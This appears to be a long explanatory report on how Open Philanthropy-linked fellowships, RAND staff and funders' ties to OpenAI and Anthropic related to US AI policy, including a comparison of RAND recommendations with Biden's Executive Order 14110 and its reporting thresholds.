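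Some older examples involve more direct financial interests. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, on Senate fellowships, was published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group where Tim Stretton works. It found that UT-Battelle, the contractor that manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. In 2015 Alexander became chairman of the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget. He also led an effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on wasteful computer spending while a fellow with a $168,000 salary from UT-Battelle worked for him. POGO did not show that this fellow worked on the exemption. Many of the stories about Horizon likewise show that fellows were close to policymakers without showing that they influenced policy.

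### What the law allows

Bordelon's October article named the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) as the law that lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". For Capitol Hill this appears to be a mistake. The IPA provides for temporary assignments to a "Federal agency", and the definition in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and a list of bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. Neither members' offices nor congressional committees are on the list. The Office of Personnel Management can add "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with the Library of Congress. (The Office of Technology Assessment is still listed, three decades after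 it closed.)

The Act is a more plausible basis for placing fellows in federal agencies than in Congress. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is providing advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon could argue that it qualifies. The Washington Examiner repeated the claim about Congress in 2025.

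Congressional fellowships depend on exceptions in each chamber's ethics rules. Senate Rule 38 forbids private subsidies for official work. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* allows a fellowship if the supervising senator decides it is primarily of educational benefit to the fellow. The committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) defines fellows broadly enough to include those with an outside sponsor, as Horizon's fellows have. Under Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone from outside the government who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the work lasts more than four weeks, the fellow's supervisor must also report who is paying and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end.

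The House has a similar exception. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education programme who continues to receive "usual compensation" from a sponsoring employer. Someone who leaves a job to live on a Horizon stipend does not fit this definition very well. This is probably not a serious obstacle, because in one of the manual's worked examples the committee would let a member accept a visiting fellow whose only income is a stipend from an educational programme. House fellows may not use business cards that suggest the House employs them. The committee also concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees, which leaves the member responsible for what a fellow does.

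The Senate permits fellowships on condition that they are mainly for the fellow's education and not a way of getting the office's work done. This is in tension with supporters' usual argument that Congress needs fellows because it lacks expert staff. To show that its fellowships are educational, Horizon can point to its training, its mentoring and the many fellows who arrive with no policy experience. That is harder to show for the senior fellows it introduced in its 2027 call, who typically have at least 12 years' experience, earn $190,000 or more and may advise senior decision-makers. If Horizon places them in the Senate, their pay would be above the level ($150,160 in 2025) at which a fellow working more than 60 days must file a personal financial disclosure.

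Compliance with the reporting rule used to be poor. POGO read all 2,014 forms on file at the Senate's records office in April 2016 and found that about 27% did not name the source of the fellow's pay. Of the IEEE-USA fellows who had worked in Senate offices, 76% had no paperwork on file. The forms were on paper, and the public had to visit the office during business hours to see them. The House required no such report. These figures predate Horizon and cannot show how its hosts behaved, but they help explain why a reporter in 2023 would go to a fellowship's website to find out who was paying congressional staff.

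### The ethics standard urged by the critics

Stretton argued in October 2023 that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where the funder might gain. In December he applied the same reasoning to the AAAS cohort, and said most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

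The Senate already has a similar rule. A fellow whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. A 2013 version of the guidance, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition on Unofficial Office Accounts*, contains the same restriction, so senators who took Horizon fellows could have known about it for ten years.

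Whether it applied to those fellows depends on what "interest" means. If it means a financial interest, the answer depends on whether Open Philanthropy's donors stood to profit from AI legislation. If it includes a policy interest, a fellow living mainly on Open Philanthropy's money would have had to stay away from AI, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to take AI risks seriously. But that reading would also stop a health foundation from sponsoring a fellow to work on health policy, as the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation does. The House manual's example suggests the narrower, financial meaning. In it, a scientist who is still paid by her employer, a pharmaceutical company, may work for a committee as long as she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company.

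The word "primarily" also produces an odd result. Five technology companies with an obvious commercial stake in AI regulation supplied about 35% of the AAAS money, so if "primarily" means more than half, their contributions alone would not bring those fellows under the restriction. The first Horizon cohort, backed by a single foundation, came much closer. In the questions and answers on its current page, the Senate Ethics Committee states more broadly that fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds their programme. Read literally, that sentence would cover both cohorts and much of the rest of the fellowship system. The committee also tells fellows to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Neither Politico nor the Examiner reported any finding of a violation by a Horizon or AAAS fellow.

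David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their connection with Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared this to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff in Congress through a foundation that only appeared independent.

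Zwetsloot says he always planned to turn the project into an independent organisation with several funders, which would be an innocent reason for using an intermediary. Open Philanthropy's public list of the first fellows also counts against deliberate concealment. But Skaggs identified a weakness in the reporting system, because a Senate form can list Horizon as the source of a salary without listing Horizon's donors. POGO had found the same problem with an earlier fellow, whose form named AAAS although IEEE-USA was his sponsor. Requiring the form to list any donor who supplies a large share of an intermediary's budget would meet much of Skaggs's objection without keeping specialists off the subjects they know.

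The replies to Stretton mostly addressed motive and control. Levine denied that financial interests drove the foundation, its donors or its grantees. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policies, that Horizon did not direct anyone to a particular office, and that it would refuse money from donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a donor who asked for a vote on a bill, but it is less useful against one who simply expects that more people with an interest in AI risk will bring the subject more attention. That expectation is close to what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 about building a community around its own priorities.

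Moore offered a different defence, saying that fellows who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests" because an office without them has to ask the companies, as he once did. This is persuasive as long as the fellow's funder is not the special interest that needs checking. POGO called fellowships valuable and did not want Congress to abolish them. It asked for electronic filing, disclosure in the House and more supervision in the Senate.

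Kevin Kosar raised the problem that most fellows leave within a year or two, so Congress keeps having to start again. This would be a problem even if every donor were disinterested. Moore estimated that two thirds of TechCongress fellows hoped to stay in Congress, while just under a third managed it.

### Horizon's growth since 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown a good deal since the stories appeared. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and has another 35 in its 2026 cohort, the largest so far, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. In *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress announced 15 fellows for 2026, all in Congress, whereas Horizon's total includes fellows at agencies and think tanks. Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. That is better retention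 than Kosar's criticism would suggest, though alumni who work at think tanks don't add to the expertise of congressional committees.

The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices among Horizon's hosts, and fellows have also gone to the conservative Heritage Foundation. TechCongress deliberately splits its placements equally between the parties. Horizon leaves the choice to fellows and offices, so the Republican majority in the Examiner's count suggests that Republican offices wanted fellows too. This makes it hard to argue that the programme served one party's agenda, but a funder interested in AI risk would have good reason to want fellows in both parties' offices.

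In their tax filings, 11 funders reported giving Horizon $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, or about 39% of the total. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not show who chose to give it. Open Philanthropy's grants sometimes come from such funds, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share may have been considerably larger. In 2023, Levine declined to tell Politico how much the foundation had spent on Horizon fellows after the first grant, saying the number was "in flux".

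Horizon publishes its fellows' placements and some of their accomplishments, and the Examiner drew on those profiles. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Another had studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to continue in government. The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and had introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

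The two profiles are good evidence that fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists support. The Banks example is weaker because export controls are also popular with national security hawks, as the Examiner acknowledged, and a Republican senator worried about China did not need a fellow to suggest them. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that the host organisation decides what fellows work on.

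### Ben Buchanan's assignment to the White House

Benjamin Buchanan, who was not a Horizon fellow but had links to the same funding, did join the White House through the IPA. He had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy largely paid for. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought Buchanan in to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on documents about the appointment that the outlet obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

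According to the documents, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work in government, and Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET did not subsidise it. His position was financially quite different from that of a Horizon fellow in the Senate. He still had a post to return to at a university whose think tank depended on one donor, and an official in that position could hesitate to offend the donor. Senator Ted Cruz objected to such appointments in 2024, arguing that they let funders shape policy from inside the government.

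The evidence for the headline's claim that the nonprofit "shaped" policy is weaker. Buchanan played an important part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. But Anthropic's later support does not show that Moskovitz caused the policy, particularly since officials had their own national security reasons for it. The Examiner itself cautioned that the two men's ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors had dictated their opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

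Buchanan told the paper that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

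## How much of Biden's AI order came from RAND?

RAND acknowledges that it helped with Executive Order 14110, which makes the order the best-documented case of an organisation that had received Open Philanthropy money contributing directly to federal AI policy. RAND says its staff supplied only initial recommendations, while Politico reported that they supplied substantial drafts. Many readers also inferred, without direct evidence, that a donor's priorities had become government policy.

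### RAND's account and Politico's

Politico's story of 16 December 2023 connected RAND's drafts mainly with section 4 of the order, which covers AI safety and security. Senator Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter summarises the story and attributes the drafts to RAND's senior information scientist (Jeff Alstott) and other staff. Schreckinger (2023) described the finding more cautiously in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, his newsletter interview with Bordelon, saying that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order.

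Other outlets went further than Politico. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) claimed that RAND's work had included "drafting the final documents". This is probably a misreading, since Cruz had strong reason to repeat the claim and did not.

RAND's description of its role has shifted a little. In December 2023 its spokesperson spoke of initial recommendations. In 2025 RAND told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". This need not contradict Matheny's acknowledgement, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped, since he could have been speaking for the organisation without having done the work himself. But having "no role" in crafting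 the order would not rule out indirect influence. Matheny had told three congressional committees in 2023 what he thought the government should do, and officials could read his testimony whether or not they ever spoke to him.

RAND's mention of requests also bears on who took the initiative. An AI researcher quoted by Politico, and later by the conservative site Liberty Nation, argued that a think tank is giving technical assistance when it helps officials carry out their own priorities, but running an "influence operation" when it acts as "the initial recommender for key provisions". The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. If an official asks an expert what to do about biological weapons, the expert is both responding to a request and the initial recommender. The emails between RAND and the White House would show how open-ended the requests were. In September 2024 Cruz asked RAND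 for a detailed account of its role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order.

### What section 4 required

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces the text of Biden's order. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4 also creates duties for private companies. Other sections cover subjects such as civil rights, workers and privacy.

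The order's central provision gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

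A developer had to tell the government about its training activities and how it protected them, who held the model's weights and how securely, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

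Companies and other owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The requirement covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the reporting threshold for models, which was 10^26 operations. Actual training would take longer because training runs don't achieve the theoretical maximum.

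The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. Using it meant Biden did not need new legislation. This was a broad use of the Act, because the stated purpose of the reports was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which treats the safety of a commercial product as a matter of defence supply.

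Section 4 relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for its rules on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The Commerce Department was to propose requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities. Neither rule covered customers in the United States.

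The last main provision concerned companies that make DNA to order, since a customer might order the parts of a dangerous virus. It gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening purchases and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had no direct obligation to follow it, but those that didn't would lose much of the academic market.

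### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz claims in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. Alstott presented them to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The table compares them with section 4 of the order. A match is close if the order imposes much the same duty on much the same people, partial if it covers the subject but imposes a weaker duty or applies to a narrower group, and absent if the order has no counterpart.

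| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, security for the clusters, and identity checks on anyone running a very large computation | Reports on clusters, no security standard for them, and identity checks for foreign customers only | Partial |
| Require security procedures for models above 10^26 operations | The same threshold, but developers only report what security they have | Partial |
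| Require independent assessment before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back unsafe models | Developers report red-team results, with no independent assessor and no power to hold a model back | Partial |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing comparable | Absent |
| Require sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to check their customers | A framework that includes customer screening, backed by conditions on research funding | Partial |
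| Require screening of DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, and support a shared screening system | The same framework, with work on standards, databases and stress tests, but no set length | Partial |

Cruz's claim is therefore an exaggeration. The order addresses the subjects of five recommendations but adopts none of them in full. The third is the weakest partial match and the most open to dispute. Alstott compared his proposed independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which can block a launch. Under the order, a company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day. The closest provision to Alstott's idea told the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could be misused to make weapons and recommend ways of regulating the models concerned, which left the decision for later.

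Even the part of the first recommendation closest to the order differs from it in scale. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, so reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 would take about 100,000 of them. Alstott wanted reports from clusters a tenth of that size. If RAND wrote the first draft of this provision, someone may have relaxed it considerably later.

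Both texts use the figure of 10^26 operations. Alstott described it as several times larger than any previous AI system, so the general reporting threshold for models applied to no existing system when he testified. Cruz overlooks this when he complains in his letter that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", since a start-up building a customer-service chatbot had nothing to report.

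### Matheny's earlier testimony

One of Matheny's proposals matches the order more closely than any of Alstott's, and it came earlier. On 22 June 2023, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told the House Science Committee that companies should have to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for training runs. His proposal closely matches the order's reporting requirement, although his suggested threshold for clusters, 1,000 chips, was much lower than the order's.

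His other recommendations that day were only partial matches. He wanted federal contracts to make cloud companies check the identity of all customers who train large models, but the order used regulation and covered only foreigners. He also wanted contracts with AI developers to require customer checks and protection against theft, whereas section 4 made developers describe their protections. Risk assessment before training and testing before release matched only partly for the same reason as Alstott's version. He asked for more resources for NIST, too. The order gave the agency a long list of tasks, but a president cannot appropriate the money for them.

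Matheny's research agenda also matched the order only in part. Section 4 supports work on evaluating models, but it has no counterpart to his proposals for AI agents that reliably keep to a set of values, for controls built into chips to stop people training unsafe models, or for prize competitions in safety research.

The idea of reporting developed in public over the spring. On 8 March, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, suggested only that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. On 19 April, Matheny (2023) set out a detailed plan in *Artificial Intelligence*, urging the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report clusters, training runs and models. He put the threshold for training runs at 10^27 "bit operations", or about 6 × 10^25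 ordinary operations if a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations. That is a little below the figure in the order.

The April testimony is the best public evidence of RAND's influence. It paired a particular kind of report with a particular statute more than six months before Biden's order did. It is better evidence than the September testimony that Cruz cited, because by September the White House had probably been working on the order for some time and Alstott could have known what was in it.

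### What the matches can prove

A resemblance between two documents is evidence that one influenced the other only to the extent that it would be unlikely to arise independently. Fox News reported that the order "mirrored many effective altruist goals" and cited the order's statement that harnessing AI for good requires mitigating its substantial risks. Almost any government in 2023 could have written that sentence, so it doesn't show that RAND influenced the order.

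The threshold of 10^26 is a more specific match, but two people could have arrived at it independently. Given the size of the largest models in 2023, it was the obvious choice for an official who wanted a round number above every existing model but within reach of the next generation. The Defense Production Act is a more distinctive match, though a White House lawyer who wanted to compel companies to report without waiting for Congress would have had few statutes to choose from. The combination of these two with clusters, training runs and weights is harder to attribute to chance than any one of them, and RAND admits having made recommendations for some provisions. RAND therefore likely contributed to the reporting requirement, but the texts cannot show whether the order would have included one without RAND's involvement.

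Several parts of section 4 have other plausible origins. The rules on foreign cloud customers build on an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, two years before the RAND testimony. Biden cited that order in his message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*. Health officials had issued voluntary screening guidance to DNA suppliers in 2010, and section 4 told the science office to draw on existing government guidance.

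Another likely source is the set of voluntary commitments that Nevo cited, which leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The first seven companies promised to test their models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks. More joined in September, and Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) puts the final number at over a dozen. The published text listed subjects that red-team tests should cover, including lower barriers to making biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to control other systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4 of the order calls for developers' test results on nearly the same list. Self-replication is one of the order's plainest references to the dangers that worry effective altruists, but neither Alstott's recommendations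 nor Matheny's mention it, so the companies' commitments are a more likely source for this passage than RAND.

The commitments also complicate the September comparison. When Alstott recommended security for advanced models, the White House had already obtained promises on the subject, so he may have been asking Congress to make an existing policy compulsory. The government could have influenced RAND, rather than the reverse.

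Red-teaming had support well outside the effective-altruist network. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the record of the June hearing, includes testimony from the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who appeared on the same panel as Matheny. With the White House's support, she was helping to design what she called the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet, and she recommended public investment in red-teaming and legal protection for testers. She had led responsible-AI teams at Accenture and Twitter, and her concern was public accountability. Officials could have got the idea of including red-team tests in the order from her as easily as from RAND.

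Other think tanks are a less useful alternative explanation. Dewey Murdick of CSET also testified at that hearing, and Paul Scharre of CNAS had argued for licensing, which is stricter than anything in the order. If either had supplied an idea, RAND would deserve less of the credit or blame, but Open Philanthropy would deserve no less, because it funded both CSET and CNAS.

The line between RAND and the White House is unclear. Alstott had worked at both the National Security Council and the White House science office, and Matheny, who had brought in Buchanan, worked at the White House until June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. Some of what looks like outside advice in 2023 may have continued work that the same people had begun as officials, and whose results their former colleagues already knew.

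RAND's influence on the order would show the donors' influence only if their money had changed what RAND recommended, and the dates make this less likely. Matheny raised the tracking of hardware in March, and Open Philanthropy's first grant of 2023 to RAND came in April. The two sides may have been discussing the grant by March, but Matheny's commitment to the cause was much older. Fox News quotes a 2017 speech in which he told an effective-altruist audience that there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. The grants may instead have paid for people with the time to turn his views into proposals.

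### The April licensing proposal

RAND staff also wanted licensing, a much stronger measure than reports. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He sent it on 19 April 2023, the day Matheny testified about the Defense Production Act. The proposal was meant to persuade Congress to pass requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

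He told the recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the contents of the email and explained that the proposal was not yet final. Drafts are commonly held back for that reason, but this one went to 40 congressional staff, which is a large readership for a draft. A finished RAND report goes through formal review and discloses its funding. The staff got a RAND scientist's advice without either safeguard, and critics of licensing had no chance to answer it.

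The executive order did not create a licensing system. It required companies to give the government information about certain models, but they did not need permission to train or release them. This does not show that the White House rejected Alstott's idea, since licensing would probably have needed an act of Congress, and he had addressed his proposal to Congress. But the most ambitious policy known to have come from RAND's staff that year was missing from the order they reportedly shaped. Politico reported that Matheny had also recommended licensing, before the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Licensing was not among the five recommendations in his prepared testimony, so he may have raised it in answer to a question.

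### Unease inside RAND

Some RAND employees were unhappy about its work on AI. Bordelon had obtained audio of a meeting at which they raised their concerns, and Schreckinger reports in the introduction to the newsletter interview that some worried RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. The recording is good evidence that the dispute was real, but weaker evidence of how many of RAND's nearly 2,000 employees shared the worry or whether they had seen a funder change anything.

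RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's money had no effect on its recommendations. Hiday said that the organisation had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". When Schneider asked about independence and influence in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny said that a study's sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. He added that RAND often challenges the question, and perhaps a third of the time persuades the sponsor to accept a better one.

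This is a reasonable rule for a study commissioned by a client such as the Air Force, which might prefer one answer to another. It does less to address the worry Bordelon described in the newsletter, that funders choose the subject and leave the conclusions alone. In his account, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond an area of focus. RAND could follow its guidelines perfectly and still produce a lot of work on catastrophic AI risk because a donor had paid for it.

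The discretionary grants also fit the rule awkwardly because Matheny decided how to spend them, so in practice he chose the research questions. This protected RAND's researchers from the foundation's influence, but it would not have reassured staff who thought their president was too close to effective altruism.

The foundation provided a small share of RAND's budget. Its pages list about $30 million for RAND in 2023, some of it for use over more than one year. Schneider gives RAND's annual revenue as more than $350 million, so the grants came to less than 9% of a year's income. But most of the rest paid for work that government sponsors had specified, and money a think tank can use freely affects its direction more than its share of the budget suggests. Matheny told Schneider that RAND's freely usable money came from foundations and a few especially ambitious government projects. Open-ended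 work included a new technology and security fellowship, whose fellows could decide how to spend about 80% of their time.

Matheny also believed that "personnel is policy", and said that interviewers for some roles on long-term issues asked candidates about compassion for future generations. The question favours candidates who already think about the distant future, and a sceptical colleague could fairly see it as a way of recruiting people who agreed with Matheny, though plenty of people who have never heard of effective altruism could answer it well.

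Recruitment had not produced agreement within RAND, however. A RAND newsletter on AI risk quoted Nidhi Kalra, who worried less about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality. Another RAND expert, Edward Geist, described AI as a potential "amplifier for human stupidity". RAND distributed these opinions itself, which would have been unlikely if it were devoted to a single view of AI risk.

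### The order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The statutory notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces parts of the US Code, cite section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of Biden's orders. Fox News instead attributes the revocation to Trump's own order on AI, which he signed three days later. In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, two RAND researchers had warned that Biden's order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

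The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement but did not abolish the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had set up at NIST. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that the new administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune judged the institute "effectively done for anyway".

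## Did the funders or AI companies stand to profit?

Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, owned shares in Anthropic when Politico's first story appeared in October 2023, so he had a financial interest in how Washington treated AI companies. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight went further, saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That would be accurate only if the foundation was acting for the industry. Open Philanthropy had several links with OpenAI and Anthropic, but most gave nobody a share of the companies' profits.

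### The ties between the funders and the companies

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, and the foundation received a board seat but no shares. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, took the seat and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the research the money would fund, so it was openly buying influence over an AI developer in the hope of making it more careful.

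The same announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Both men advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions while working as researchers at OpenAI, which the foundation was funding. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. Karnofsky has acknowledged a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through Daniela, now his wife. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him.

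In 2016 Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. The investment gave Altman a stake in Asana's success but did not give Moskovitz a share in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo was also a director of both companies.

Moskovitz acquired his stake in Anthropic in 2021 through its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. In its announcement, Anthropic named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Eric Schmidt, whose own network of privately paid advisers Politico investigated in 2022, as a participant. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz among the participants in its next round, which Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led.

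Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. However, as a director, Muehlhauser had a legal duty to Anthropic while he was helping to decide which policy researchers received grants. He left the board in 2024.

Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, from September 2023 to the end of that year. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, which is meant to stop investors from overriding safety. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". The trust has become more powerful since then. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026)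 describes it as controlling the board.

| Tie | Kind | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's investment in Asana | Equity, but in Moskovitz's company | 2016 | Not reported |
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI | Gift | 2017 | After three years |
| Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | Governance | 2017 | 2021 |
| Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | Family, with an indirect financial interest | Engaged by 2017 | Continues |
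| Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic | Equity | 2021 | Moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | Governance, no financial interest | By 2023 | 2024 |
| Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust | Governance, no financial interest | September 2023 | End of 2023 |

In autumn 2023, the people around Open Philanthropy known to have a financial interest in an AI company were Moskovitz and Tuna, through Moskovitz's shares, and Karnofsky, through his marriage. Levine's statement that financial interests did not motivate the funders may be true, but those interests did exist.

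The ties to OpenAI had also weakened by then. According to a New York Times article extracted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. VentureBeat noted that the directors who were not employees all had connections to effective altruism. Whatever the directors' reasons, dismissing Altman was an unlikely way to protect OpenAI's profits. He was back within days. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's annual survey, treats the episode as a sign of the limits of such governance schemes, because Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and supplier, and a workforce the company could not replace both had power over it.

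### Would licensing have protected the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, which she said "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage. The usual economic argument is that much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a firm of any size, so a large firm can spread it over more sales.

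Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because they build less dangerous systems and "need not be subject to such requirements".

An example with invented figures illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year for any developer the rule covers. A large developer has revenue of $1 billion, while a small one has revenue of $20 million and a profit of $4 million, so the compliance costs would put the small one out of business. Its customers would then move to the large developer, which would earn an extra $10 million from them because it has already paid for its models and staff. An alternative rule with a compute threshold, like the one in Biden's order, would exempt the small developer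 because it is below the threshold.

| Illustrative figures, per year | No threshold | Threshold exempts the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer's compliance cost | $5 million (0.5% of revenue) | $5 million (0.5% of revenue) |
| Small developer's compliance cost | $5 million (25% of revenue) | $0 |
| Small developer's profit or loss | $1 million loss, so it closes | $4 million profit |
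| Large developer's gain from its rival's customers | $10 million | $0 |
| Net effect on the large developer | Gains $5 million | Loses $5 million |

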